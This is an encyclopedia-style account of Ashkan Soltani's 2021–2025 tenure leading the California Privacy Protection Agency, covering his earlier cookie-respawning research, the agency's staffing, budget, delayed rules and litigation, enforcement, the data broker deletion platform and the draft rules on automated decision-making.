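# Ashkan Soltani at the California Privacy Protection Agency, 2021 to 2025

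## Soltani's earlier career and the post he took in 2021

Ashkan Soltani is a privacy researcher and technologist who served as the first executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes and enforces the state's rules on consumer data. Before taking the job, he had spent more than a decade studying how companies track people online and had helped write the laws he would administer. He started on 4 October 2021 as the agency's first employee, announced on 8 November 2024 that he was leaving, and left in January 2025. By the time of the announcement, the agency had about 45 employees, according to its *CPPA Executive Director To Depart in Early 2025* (2024).

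### The law, the board and the director

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold on them, including the right to tell a business not to sell it. At first the state's Attorney General wrote the CCPA's regulations and enforced the law. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA and created an agency to take over writing the regulations. The agency can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a minor's data, and the Attorney General can still sue.

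A five-member board governs the agency. Under Civil Code section 1798.199.10, the Governor picks the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly pick one each. Board members earn $100 for each day they spend on official duties, so the job is not full-time. Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 24. Establishment of California Privacy Protection Agency* reproduces these provisions.

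The director's job is full-time, but the law firm Kelley Drye (2021) counted only two mentions of it in Proposition 24. Under Section 1798.199.30, the board appoints the director, who must follow the agency's policies and regulations. Section 1798.199.35 lets the board delegate authority to the director between meetings, "except with respect to resolution of enforcement actions and rulemaking authority." In practice, the director's staff can draft a regulation or investigate a company, but only the board can adopt the regulation or resolve the case.

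On 18 October 2021, two weeks after Soltani started, a deputy attorney general told the board that the director could do very little without a delegation of authority (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2021, minutes). The board then approved a one-year delegation by three votes to two. The draft it considered, *Delegation of Authority* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2021), covered day-to-day administration and the hiring of staff, except that the board kept final approval of the Chief Privacy Auditor, the official who would audit businesses.

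The two members who voted no, Lydia de la Torre and Chris Thompson, wanted the board to approve other senior hires too. Thompson said he would hold that view whoever the director was. The board settled the matter 5–0 a month later, according to its minutes for 15 November (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2021). Soltani would hear the board's views in closed session before hiring a general counsel or a head of communications, but he would make the decision.

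The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook* (2024), which the board adopted weeks before Soltani left, describes a similar arrangement. The director runs daily operations and manages the staff, and the board can dismiss the director with or without cause. Board members set general enforcement priorities but stay out of individual investigations because the board is the final judge in the agency's cases.

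### Tracking that survived deletion

Soltani's first well-known research was a study at the University of California, Berkeley, of how websites tracked people who had tried to avoid it. A cookie is a small file that a website, or an advertising company with code on the site, stores in a visitor's browser. It often holds a unique number, and deleting it should break the link between visits. Many people deleted their cookies, so advertisers could no longer count visitors reliably.

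Soltani, Canty and colleagues (2009), in *Flash Cookies and Privacy*, showed how some companies got around this. Adobe's Flash Player, which at the time ran much of the video on the web, had its own storage in a folder outside the browser. "Flash cookies" in that folder had no expiry date by default, and every browser on the computer shared them. Clearing the browser's history or cookies did nothing to them. The tracking worked like this:

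1. A visitor opens a page that contains Flash content, which may be invisible. A tracking company's code writes the same identification number into an ordinary cookie and a Flash cookie.
2. The visitor deletes all cookies through the browser. The ordinary cookie disappears and the Flash copy stays.
3. On the next visit the code finds no ordinary cookie, reads the number from the Flash copy and writes it into a new ordinary cookie.
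4. The company now has the same number for the same person, who believes they have started afresh.

The researchers called this "respawning", a term from video games. They found Flash cookies on 54 of the 100 most popular websites, and on 31 sites at least one Flash cookie matched an ordinary one. To test for respawning, they deleted everything except the Flash cookies, went back to the site and compared the numbers. On Hulu, a Flash cookie from the measurement company QuantCast restored QuantCast's deleted cookie. The same thing happened with other companies' cookies on AOL, Mapquest and About.com.

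The researchers also opted out of QuantCast's tracking through the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, and then deleted their cookies. The tracking cookie came back without the opt-out cookie. Only four of the 100 sites mentioned Flash tracking in their privacy policies.

This pilot study tested for respawning by hand, so it could not establish how common the practice was. A year later, *A Survey of the Use of Adobe Flash Local Shared Objects* found two cases among the 100 most popular sites and none among 500 sites chosen at random. The studies used different methods, and the publicity may have deterred some companies, but respawning seems to have been limited to a few services that happened to run on very large sites.

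*Flash Cookies and Privacy II* (Ayenson, Wambach and colleagues, 2011) repeated the earlier study, with Soltani as one of the supervisors. Flash cookies had fallen to 37 of the top 100 sites. But Hulu was still respawning deleted cookies, and one of its methods, which used code from the analytics firm KISSmetrics, needed neither Flash nor cookies.

That method exploited the cache, where a browser keeps copies of files to avoid downloading them again. A server can attach a version label, called an ETag, to each file. When the browser next needs the file, it sends the label back and the server checks whether the file has changed. KISSmetrics gave every visitor a different label, so each check sent back that visitor's identification number. In a technical companion post to the paper, also titled *Flash Cookies and Privacy II*, Soltani (2011) showed that a browser sent the label even in private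 mode with all cookies blocked. Clearing the cache after every site would have prevented this tracking, but almost nobody does that.

KISSmetrics also identified each visitor by the same number across all its clients, so it could in principle connect someone's visits to Hulu with their visits to Spotify. Its chief executive replied that the company converted these numbers into separate ones for each client. Soltani conceded that he could not see inside the company's systems, but argued that the shared number would remain in its server logs unless it deleted the logs immediately.

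Lawsuits followed both papers. After the first, users sued Hulu, QuantCast and others. QuantCast had already changed its code, and in a 2011 settlement it and Clearspring, another tracking company, promised not to use Flash to respawn cookies or as a substitute for them in tracking. Together with a third firm, VideoEgg, they agreed to pay $3.4 million. As Soltani (2011) pointed out in his summary of the second paper, these promises did not bind websites such as Hulu. They also covered only Flash, and ETags are a different technique. KISSmetrics stopped respawning on 29 July 2011, the date on the second paper. Plaintiffs sued within days, and the company settled in January 2013 for $500,000.

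### Government and newspapers

Between the two studies Soltani joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He was one of its first staff technologists, from 2010 to 2011, and led technical investigations of companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter, according to *Ashkan Soltani*, a profile by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. He returned in October 2014 as chief technologist, advising the commission on policy and helping to set up its Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which expanded the FTC's own capacity to study digital products. He was also a senior adviser to the US chief technology officer in the Obama White House.

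Soltani was the main technical consultant on "What They Know", a *Wall Street Journal* series on online tracking that was a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize in 2012. In 2013 he and the reporter Barton Gellman used Edward Snowden's documents to report in the *Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was collecting email address books in bulk, tapping links at Yahoo and Google, and tracking cellphone locations worldwide. The *Post* shared the 2014 Pulitzer Prize for Public Service for its coverage of the agency's surveillance.

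### The privacy laws and the Global Privacy Control

Soltani then helped draft both the CCPA and Proposition 24. The law firm Hunton (2021) said he was known for that role, and the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, called him one of the laws' architects. Neither said which provisions he wrote. De la Torre, one of the members who voted against the delegation, had worked with him to get both laws enacted.

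He also helped develop the Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal that lets people exercise the CCPA's right to opt out without having to find and click a link on every site. A person switches on the setting once, in a browser or an add-on, and the browser then adds a short line (`Sec-GPC: 1`) to every request it sends to a website. Scripts on the page can also read the setting. A site that honors the signal treats the visitor as if they had clicked "do not sell my personal information".

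GPC does not block ad trackers, although *California's new privacy chief could push for rules on email-based ad identifiers*, in the trade publication Digiday, described it as a tool that does. The trackers can still load, and each company decides whether to sell the data. Do Not Track, an earlier signal that Soltani also helped design, shows how weak a mere request can be. In the KISSmetrics logs he published in 2011, his browser sends a Do Not Track line in the same HTTP request as the persistent identification number.

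GPC had a better chance because the Attorney General's regulations under the CCPA required businesses to honor such signals. When Soltani took office, people disagreed about whether that requirement would survive Proposition 24. Julian Canetti of the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce told the board in November 2021 that under the new law a business could choose between obeying the signal and posting an opt-out link. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had worked on GPC with Soltani, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this was "a bad faith interpretation of the law". The board would have to decide, and Soltani, one of the signal's developers, ran the staff that would advise it.

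### The appointment

The board advertised the director's job on 28 July 2021 and closed applications on 29 August, according to Urban's *Chairperson's Update* (2021). Almost everything after that happened in closed session, which California's open-meeting law allows for appointments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Board Meeting* (2021) shows that the board decided on 8 September to make someone an offer. Urban did not name the candidate, who may not have been Soltani. The board met privately again on 24 September for more than four hours and chose Soltani, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's minutes for that day (2021) do not record the decision.

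The public learned of the choice of Soltani on 4 October and of the vote two weeks later. The vote was 3–2, with Urban, Vinhcent Le and Angela Sierra in favor and Thompson and de la Torre against. Both dissenters welcomed him warmly. Neither publicly explained their vote beyond mentioning that there had been other very talented candidates.

Urban's reasons were Soltani's background in technology and his work on the two laws, which in her view gave him "a thorough understanding of California privacy law", according to Orrick's *Soltani to head the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2021). One could also see his part in writing the laws as a risk, since a drafter may enforce what he meant instead of what voters passed. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told the IAPP that he expected Soltani's background to give him a fast start, but warned that "always prioritizing pro-privacy outcomes" would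 serve California badly. His concern is more about balance than authorship, and Proposition 24 itself directs the agency to pay attention to the impact on businesses.

Advertising lawyers mostly expected Soltani to be a tough regulator who would take a close interest in their clients. Dominique Shelton Leipzig of Perkins Coie predicted "granular attention on the ad tech ecosystem" and advised businesses to spend the next 15 months on compliance. Digiday thought rules might be coming on email-based identifiers, which use a person's email address, usually scrambled, to recognize them across sites. Advertisers were testing these identifiers as a replacement for cookies. Soltani had told Digiday that March that they were "more privacy-invasive than even cookies".

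Kelley Drye looked for clues in Soltani's recent testimony to the US Senate, where he had said that injunctions and restrictions change a company's core behavior and fines do not. The QuantCast settlement gives that view some support, though it also shows that an order's effect depends heavily on what it covers. Kelley Drye suggested that he might seek injunctions in California alongside penalties. That would be awkward under Proposition 24, which puts injunctions in a section on lawsuits by the Attorney General. The agency's own equivalent is an order to stop a violation, which it can issue only after a hearing. The director could propose such orders, but the board would have to approve them.

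## Building the staff and starting enforcement

When Soltani started in October 2021, the agency had no permanent staff and nine months left to finish its first regulations. Its board had first met only that June. In September, according to the agency's transcript, Urban repeated a colleague's description of this kind of work as "jumping off the cliff and building the plane on the way down".

### Hiring under state rules

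A California agency needs state approval for each position, even if it has the money to fill it. Most positions belong to a civil service class with its own qualifications and hiring procedure. At this agency only the executive director and the Chief Privacy Auditor are exempt from the civil service, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) for 14 June. Senior managers can hold "career executive assignments", which let the agency dismiss them at will, but the state's human resources department must approve each of these posts after a 30-day comment period.

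At that June meeting Urban argued that the agency needed expertise in privacy and experience of setting up a state body, and she doubted that one person would have both. She proposed hiring an executive director with the privacy expertise and a chief deputy with the setup experience. The board added a general counsel to the proposal, voted 5–0 to start recruiting for all three posts and asked Urban to look for staff on loan.

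Soltani's government experience was federal. *How California is Building the Nation's First Privacy Police*, McCabe's 2022 article for the *New York Times*, describes how he made up for this by asking other agencies for advice. He called Scott Chaney, the head of the state's Horse Racing Board, to ask how to run a small agency inside a very large government, and they discussed hiring and remote work during the pandemic. Chaney said Soltani was "literally inventing a state department". Soltani also consulted the state medical board, the consumer finance regulator and the Department of Justice.

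Soltani's first staff came on loan from other departments, and his acting chief lawyer had worked on self-driving car rules at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Two of his most important permanent recruits, Philip Laird and Tiffany Garcia, had helped the board in 2021 as officials of the state's Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency. Laird briefed it on open-meeting and rulemaking law, and Garcia handled its early administration. Laird became general counsel and Garcia eventually became chief deputy, the administrative role that Urban had wanted from the start. Maureen Mahoney took charge of policy and legislation, and Michael Macko had joined as head of enforcement by July 2023.

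Technologists were harder to hire because the state had no job class for them. Soltani told the board in July 2023 that the closest thing was "your IT guy that fixes your printers", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023). He wanted people who could investigate how a company's software handles data. In the meantime he used a senior IT grade, with two posts planned for enforcement and two for audits. He hoped to create a job class for technologists, which he called a pet project, but expected this to take at least a year or two.

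The agency's staff mostly worked from home. Soltani thought this helped him recruit across the state. It also kept office costs low. The agency paid another department about $29,000 a year for space in Sacramento, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

The *Annual Hiring Update* (2024) by Chitambira, the agency's deputy director of administration, gives the headcount for each quarter. The following table combines these headcounts with budget figures from board meetings.

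| Fiscal year (July to June) | Permanent staff at year-end | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 0 | $5 million |
| 2021–22 | 8 | about $10 million |
| 2022–23 | 26 | $10.9 million |
| 2023–24 | 40 | $18.6 million, including $6 million carried over |

The staff grew mostly in two bursts, from 8 to 21 in the summer of 2022 and from 28 to 40 between the autumn of 2023 and June 2024. Soltani had expected faster growth. In September 2022 he forecast close to 34 employees by the end of the year, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Second Amended Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2022). The agency had 23 by then and reached 34 a year later. By November 2024 it had about 45 people in seven divisions: administration, the executive office, enforcement, legal, IT, policy and legislation, and public affairs. Chitambira's update lists no audit division, although the state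 had approved two audit posts a year earlier.

### Getting the money and spending it

Proposition 24 appropriated $5 million for the agency's first fiscal year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. Soltani compared this to "the ante in a poker game," meaning that voters had put in the first stake and the legislature could add more. But the agency still needed permission to create positions and spend the money, which it had to get through the state's annual budget cycle.

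Each autumn the staff send the Department of Finance a "budget change proposal" listing the positions they want. The proposal stays confidential until January. The Governor publishes a budget on the 10th of that month, revises it in May, and signs the final version by 1 July. In September 2022 Thompson objected that the board could not see its own agency's request before the Governor approved it. That December the board adopted a new calendar, under which it discusses priorities each summer before the staff write the proposal and reviews the proposal once it is public.

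The board used that review in March 2023 to debate adjusting the agency's budget for inflation. Soltani had not yet requested the cost-of-living adjustment, because the agency was managing on its basic allocation and the Department of Finance had agreed to include past years whenever he asked. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, thought this was indefensible. He argued that voters had already appropriated the money and that the agency should sue if the state withheld it, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) for 3 March. Le was less concerned, given the state's large deficit. The board told Soltani to ask, and he secured an additional $1.2 million for the annual budget and a one-time $600,000. De la Torre credited Mactaggart with the idea and Soltani with getting it through the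 Governor's office.

At the time, though, the agency was having trouble spending the money it already had. Proposition 24 requires it to educate the public, and a media contract for that work stalled in the state's procurement process. As a result, the agency carried $6 million, more than half of its 2022–23 budget, into the following year. The agency did eventually spend the money. Chitambira's *Budget Planning* (2024) shows that by late June 2024 it had spent $10.2 million on outside contracts, compared with $4.7 million on salaries and benefits.

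### Late rules and a lawsuit

Proposition 24 set a deadline of 1 July 2022 for final regulations in 15 areas. In June 2021 Laird calculated that to meet it, the board would need to submit them by about mid-May 2022 to the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews all state regulations. In February 2022 Soltani told the board that the rules would come later in the year, so that he could balance hiring against the difficulty of the questions. The agency had six employees that March.

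The agency published its first draft on 8 July 2022, a week after the deadline for final rules. It revised the draft in November, and the board approved the package on 3 February 2023. The Office of Administrative Law approved it on 29 March, nine months late. The rules covered 12 of the 15 areas and explained, among other things, how businesses must handle the new rights to correct personal information and to limit the use of sensitive data. They also settled the dispute over the Global Privacy Control by requiring businesses to honor the signal even if they post an opt-out link. The three missing areas were cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology.

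In *Note from the Executive Director*, Soltani (2024) wrote that a "skeleton staff of fewer than a dozen employees" had produced this package. That matches the headcount up to the first draft, but the agency had more than 20 employees by the time the board approved the final text. The small staff probably explains the late start better than it explains the nine months that followed, much of which went to public comment, revisions and review.

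The California Chamber of Commerce sued the agency on 30 March 2023, the day after the approval. Proposition 24 had required final rules by 1 July 2022 and set 1 July 2023 as the start of enforcement. Because of the year between these dates, the Chamber argued that voters had meant to give businesses a year to prepare, and that the year should start only when all 15 sets of rules were complete. The agency replied that the enforcement date did not depend on when the rules were finished and that voters had promised no grace period.

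On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin, Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento County Superior Court granted part of the Chamber's request in *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency* (2023). He held that the agency could not ignore one date while relying on the other, but he also thought that waiting for rules on all 15 areas would defeat the voters' aim of protecting privacy. He therefore delayed enforcement of each regulation separately by 12 months, so the agency could not enforce the March 2023 rules until 29 March 2024. The Attorney General's older regulations stayed in force.

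The Third District Court of Appeal reversed the Superior Court on 9 February 2024. It accepted that the agency had missed its deadline, but remarked that the Chamber had not explained why it waited nine months to sue (Duarte, 2024, *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County*). The court found no "explicit and forceful language" that required a year's delay, as Inside Privacy's *California Appeals Court Vacates Enforcement Delay of CPPA Regulations* reported. AdExchanger's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Is 'Primed And Ready' For Enforcement* wrongly credits the state Supreme Court with this ruling. On 20 February, the Chamber asked the Supreme Court to depublish the opinion, which would prevent its use as precedent, according to Hinshaw's *CCPA Revised Regulations Enforcement Date Unaffected by the California Chamber of Commerce* (2024).

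The appeal let the agency enforce its existing rules only seven weeks sooner. It mattered more for the rules still to come in three other areas, because the lower court's order would have delayed enforcement of each set by a year.

### Enforcement from July 2023

The agency's enforcement powers began on 1 July 2023 and covered only violations from that date on. Soltani's 2022–23 hiring plan had included only one enforcement position, the head of the division, because enforcement would not start until the following year. At the end of June 2023 the agency had filled 10 percent of its enforcement positions, probably with Macko and almost nobody else. A year later it had filled 82 percent.

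Macko's division started with a complaint system the agency had built itself. In July 2023 the division announced its first sweep, a review of connected vehicles, which collect data and send it elsewhere. Investigators did not have to wait for the court case to end, because the delay applied to the new regulations, not to the law as a whole.

In April 2024 Soltani explained the process at a conference of privacy professionals. As Inside Privacy reported, a case can go through these stages:

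1. The staff notice a problem through consumer complaints or their own review of an industry.
2. They write to the company, or use a subpoena to demand documents and testimony.
3. The company can negotiate a settlement, which may include a fine and changes to its practices.
4. If the two sides cannot agree, the staff file a case with the Office of Administrative Hearings, which holds a hearing and drafts a decision.
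5. The board adopts the decision or rewrites it, including the penalty.

Soltani said that the agency was still working out its procedures. The Attorney General can take over any of the agency's cases, but Soltani saw "no shortage of issues" for both offices.

He also told businesses not to count on a chance to fix violations before being penalized. The original CCPA had given them 30 days to do so. The law firm Fox Rothschild summarized his message in its notes on the talk: "The kid gloves are off. There is no right to cure." Proposition 24 had indeed removed the 30-day period, but the agency may still choose to give a company time to fix a problem, and its regulations let it consider good-faith efforts and how recently a requirement took effect.

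The day before that talk, the enforcement division issued its first advisory, a notice that explains part of the law and shows what investigators are looking for. It concerned businesses that demanded too much information from people trying to exercise their rights. A company should not need a driver's license number, for example, to delete someone's name and email address. Macko told the advertising lawyers that the advisories were meant to encourage voluntary compliance. He also said his team now included technologists, litigators and the former chief privacy officer of a Fortune 500 company, and that many of the complaints it received were about opt-out requests.

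The agency issued no fines under the CCPA before Soltani left in January 2025. Ropes & Gray's *California Court of Appeal Restores CPPA Authority to Enforce Privacy Regulations* (February 2024) noted that the agency had investigated companies but penalized none. Its first penalties came in November 2024 under a different law, the Delete Act, when it settled with two data brokers that had failed to register on time. Growbots agreed to pay $35,400 and UpLead $34,400.

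The first CCPA fine followed in March 2025, when the board approved an order requiring Honda to pay $632,500 and change its practices. The case came out of the July 2023 review of connected vehicles, so it began under Soltani and took about 20 months. One of the main allegations was that Honda had demanded too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out, the practice the April 2024 advisory had warned about. Soltani probably left other cases open too, since he wrote in November 2024 that the agency had "dozens of open investigations underway".

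Whether the agency was slow to enforce the law depends on the comparison. By April 2024, the Attorney General, with a much larger office, had announced only two major CCPA settlements in more than four years, with Sephora and DoorDash. Soltani's agency had enforcement powers for 18 months and spent much of that time hiring enforcement staff.

### Data brokers and the deletion platform

Data brokers collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. California already had a public registry of brokers, run by its Department of Justice. The Delete Act (SB 362), which the legislature passed in 2023, moved the registry to the agency and required it to build a system that would let a person ask all registered brokers at once to delete their data. When Mahoney recommended that the board support the bill, she compared the idea to an opt-out signal. Like the Global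 Privacy Control, the system replaces hundreds of separate requests with one.

Soltani wrote that his staff set up the registry in less than two months. Brokers must register by 31 January each year or face a fine of $200 a day. The enforcement division announced a sweep for unregistered brokers in October 2024, and the settlements with Growbots and UpLead came two weeks later. The fines were small, but registration matters because the deletion system covers only registered brokers.

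The agency named the system the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Staff designed it and began building it under Soltani, and it opened to the public in January 2026, a year after he left. A resident fills out a few forms, and the request goes to all registered brokers (The Markup, *How Californians can use a new state website*, 2026). Brokers had to start processing requests in August 2026 and must check for new ones every 45 days. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) reported that more than 300,000 people signed up in the first five months and that the broker list had more than 600 entries.

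In September 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency warned in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* that brokers were submitting incorrect information to the registry about what they collect and who receives it. The $200 daily fine also applies to these errors, even honest ones. The agency has also kept pursuing late registrations. In a case reported in Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*, a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 and to honor requests made through DROP.

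### Federal bills and foreign regulators

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would have overridden many state privacy laws and could have made much of this work pointless. The board voted in July 2022 to oppose the bill in that form. In early 2023 the agency, the Governor's office and the Attorney General sent Congress a joint letter against overriding California's protections. Mahoney and Soltani did much of the coordination. In July 2023, Mahoney also warned the board about a House bill on financial privacy with similar language.

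De la Torre was less sure that the agency should oppose such bills automatically. She wanted the board to ask first whether a federal law would increase or reduce people's privacy, not only which government would have authority. The board said it supported privacy protections for all Americans, but not at Californians' expense.

Soltani later wrote that the agency "fought off numerous attempts" at federal preemption. That seems to overstate its influence. Congress had been stuck on a national privacy law for years, partly over preemption, and Mahoney herself thought the financial bill was unlikely to pass the Senate.

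Soltani began making contacts abroad within weeks of his appointment. He discussed the agency with President Emmanuel Macron at a dinner in Paris in 2021 and spoke with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, in early 2022. The agency says it later signed partnerships with data protection authorities in Europe and Asia and became the first US state member with full voting rights in the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators. These arrangements let its staff share information with regulators that had done the same job for much longer.

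## Soltani's part in the draft rules on automated decisions

The rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) were the agency's most disputed project under Soltani. Proposition 24 required them, a board subcommittee that included Vinhcent Le developed them with lawyers from the staff Soltani managed, and the board voted on them. The public record does not support calling them his agenda.

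Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules letting people opt out of a business's use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), including profiling, and get information about how the business uses it. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* noted that the measure did not define ADMT, which left the drafters to do so. The measure also required rules on risk assessments, which businesses would regularly send to the agency if their use of personal information posed a significant risk to privacy or security. Alastair Mactaggart, the board member behind the measure, later described the agency's basis for the ADMT rules as 10 lines in a 60-page bill.

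### Who wrote the draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) marks the additions and deletions that the board's New Rules Subcommittee made to an earlier text. When the board discussed the draft in December 2023, general counsel Philip Laird said the subcommittee would walk members through it (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2023, transcript). Le said later that the subcommittee had started with "a very consumer friendly set of regulations" and expected public comments to show which parts should stay.

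Soltani's staff also spent more than two years consulting the public. Laird (2024), in *Agenda Item 6*, counted two rounds of written comments, which produced over 1,850 pages from more than 100 commenters, and six days of sessions that several hundred people attended. The board discussed the rules at seven meetings between March 2022 and July 2024. Laird signed the memo and recommended going ahead, while Soltani's name appears only in the letterhead.

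The board held its main debate on 8 November 2024, the day the agency announced Soltani's departure. Laird and three other staff lawyers, Lisa Kim, Kristen Anderson and Neelofer Shaikh, were there to present the rules. Soltani was due to attend remotely, but he does not speak on this item in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024).

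Mactaggart cited Soltani in arguing against the draft. Soltani had been his consultant when they wrote the privacy law and, Mactaggart said, "convinced me to leave technology out of this statute" because technology would change. Mactaggart thought the agency was now making the mistake Soltani had warned about, by requiring risk assessments for a type of software instead of for risky activities. This is one person's recollection, and Soltani may have thought differently about the new rules. He may also have influenced them in private, since the lawyers worked for him.

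### What the draft covered

The agency published the draft for formal comment two weeks after the debate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that runs computations on personal information to carry out a decision, replace a human decision-maker or "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". That last phrase meant using the software's output as "a key factor in a human's decisionmaking". For example, software that produced a score counted as ADMT if a reviewer relied on the score as a primary factor.

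This was narrower than the late 2023 definition. Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* reported that the earlier version covered software that facilitated a human decision, however small the software's part. The change probably came before March 2024, because Laird said the November text was more or less the one the board had approved that month.

Using ADMT did not by itself create any duties. The rules applied to three kinds of use:

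- **Significant decisions** about a person's access to jobs, pay, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care, criminal justice services such as bail bonds, or essential goods such as groceries and medicine.
- **Extensive profiling**, which meant systematically observing workers, students or applicants, systematically observing people in public places, or profiling people for behavioral advertising.
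- **Training** ADMT on personal information if the result could make significant decisions, identify people, analyze their bodies or emotions, or generate deepfakes.

For these uses, a business had to notify people in advance, let them opt out unless an exception applied, and carry out a risk assessment. For the first two uses, it also had to explain the software's output to anyone who asked. The risk assessment requirement was broader than the others and also covered selling personal information, most processing of sensitive information, and training generative models such as large language models. Le told the board that the rules were "not focused on generative AI". That was true of the opt-out, but a company that trained a chatbot on personal information would still have needed a risk assessment.

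### An employer that ranks applicants

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications and gives its recruiters a ranked list. Under the draft:

1. The employer first works out whether the software is ADMT. It is if the score is a key factor in whom the recruiters hire. If they read every application and give the score little weight, it is not.
2. Before using the software, the employer writes a risk assessment. This describes the purpose, the data, the logic of the scoring, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. It must say whether the employer tested the software for accuracy and discrimination, or reviewed the vendor's tests. If the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, the employer may not go ahead.
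3. Applicants receive a notice before the software processes their information. It explains why the employer uses the software, what mainly affects the score and what part humans play.
4. The employer offers an opt-out or relies on an exception. It can let applicants appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. Alternatively, it can avoid both the opt-out and the appeal if it needs the software to judge ability to do the job, uses it only for that, has tested it for accuracy and discrimination, and has safeguards in place.
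5. An applicant can ask for their own score, how the employer used it and which factors affected it most.
6. The employer sends the agency a short version of the risk assessment. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full version within 10 business days.

Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned of "heavy burdens" in *Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity and More*. For hiring, most of the burden would have been documentation and testing. An employer that had tested its software could still have rejected applicants by rank without offering an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

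The draft also gave rejected job applicants less protection than some other people. A business that used ADMT to refuse a loan or dismiss an employee would have had 15 business days to remind the person of their right to an explanation. Refusing to hire someone did not require this reminder, so an applicant would have had to remember the right from the original notice.

The draft rules would have let applicants opt out of having their applications used to train the employer's scoring software, and none of the exceptions would have applied.

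### The votes

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Summary table of motions* gives these tallies:

| Date | Motion | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Advance the cybersecurity audit rules to formal rulemaking | 5–0 |
| 8 December 2023 | Revise the risk assessment draft and bring it back | 5–0 |
| 8 December 2023 | Revise the ADMT draft and bring it back | 5–0 |
| 8 March 2024 | Advance the risk assessment and ADMT drafts | 3–2 |
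| 8 November 2024 | Advance the whole package to formal rulemaking | 4–1 |

Mactaggart cast one of the two votes against in March, and Lydia de la Torre probably cast the other. Staff spent the spring and summer on the economic analysis and other documents that formal rulemaking requires. By November, de la Torre had left the board and Drew Liebert, who had worked for the legislature for 20 years, had joined. Liebert, Le, Jeffrey Worthe and the chair, Jennifer Urban, voted in favor, and Mactaggart voted against.

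### Mactaggart's examples

Mactaggart supported the cybersecurity rules but wanted to remove the articles on risk assessments and automated decision-making technology. He said the draft required risk assessments from "almost any business using software" and the agency could never review tens of thousands of them. His examples included email, a barbershop's booking system, a real estate agent's alerts about new listings, and a chain store's use of Solver, an Excel tool available since 1990, to set its opening hours.

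Some of these examples look wrong. The draft did treat some uses of spreadsheets as ADMT. For example, a business might run a regression analysis on its best managers' personal information, look for the same characteristics among junior employees, and promote the ones who match. The draft counted this as ADMT because the analysis replaces human judgment. It did not count a spreadsheet that a manager uses only to add up evaluation scores from colleagues, since people made the evaluations. Mactaggart's Solver example would not have needed a risk assessment either, because a store's opening hours are not a significant decision about a person.

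Laird told the board that some of the examples it had heard would fall outside the rules because of exceptions and details in the definitions. He did not say which ones before the members voted.

Mactaggart's argument about the words "access to" was better. The draft counted any decision that resulted in access to essential goods as significant, so it could be read to cover the software that organizes a grocery delivery. A customer could then ask Instacart to deliver the food without that software. The company could offer a human appeal instead, but Mactaggart doubted this would work for millions of orders. He wanted the rules to cover only denials, such as a rejected loan application.

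Le, the subcommittee member who had worked on the draft, agreed with many of these points. He said he did not want to require risk assessments for a Booking.com reservation, and he acknowledged that the wording did not yet limit the rules to high-risk situations. The draft listed housing but did not mention hotels, so it may not have covered such a reservation anyway.

### Decisions with a human involved

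Mactaggart also wanted to drop the opt-out wherever a human was materially involved in the decision. He said the California provision came from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that Colorado's privacy law took a similar approach. Urban replied that, as she understood it, the drafters of California's law had deliberately removed "solely". She also did not want companies to escape the rules by pretending that a person was making the decision.

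Labor and consumer groups worried most that companies would decide for themselves that the rules did not apply to them, and thought the draft already made this too easy. Matt Scherer, who leads the Workers' Rights Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the board that companies almost always describe their software as making recommendations, with a human having the final say. A company could adopt a policy telling managers not to rely too heavily on a score, decide that the score was not a key factor, and stop complying. Workers and regulators often do not know that the software exists, so they often could not challenge the company's decision.

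Scherer gave the example of the health insurer Cigna, which ProPublica reported had used an algorithm to reject in bulk claims that doctors were supposed to review. He also pointed to a study suggesting that employers had avoided New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring in much the way he feared. He asked the board to restore the broader definition from the earlier draft.

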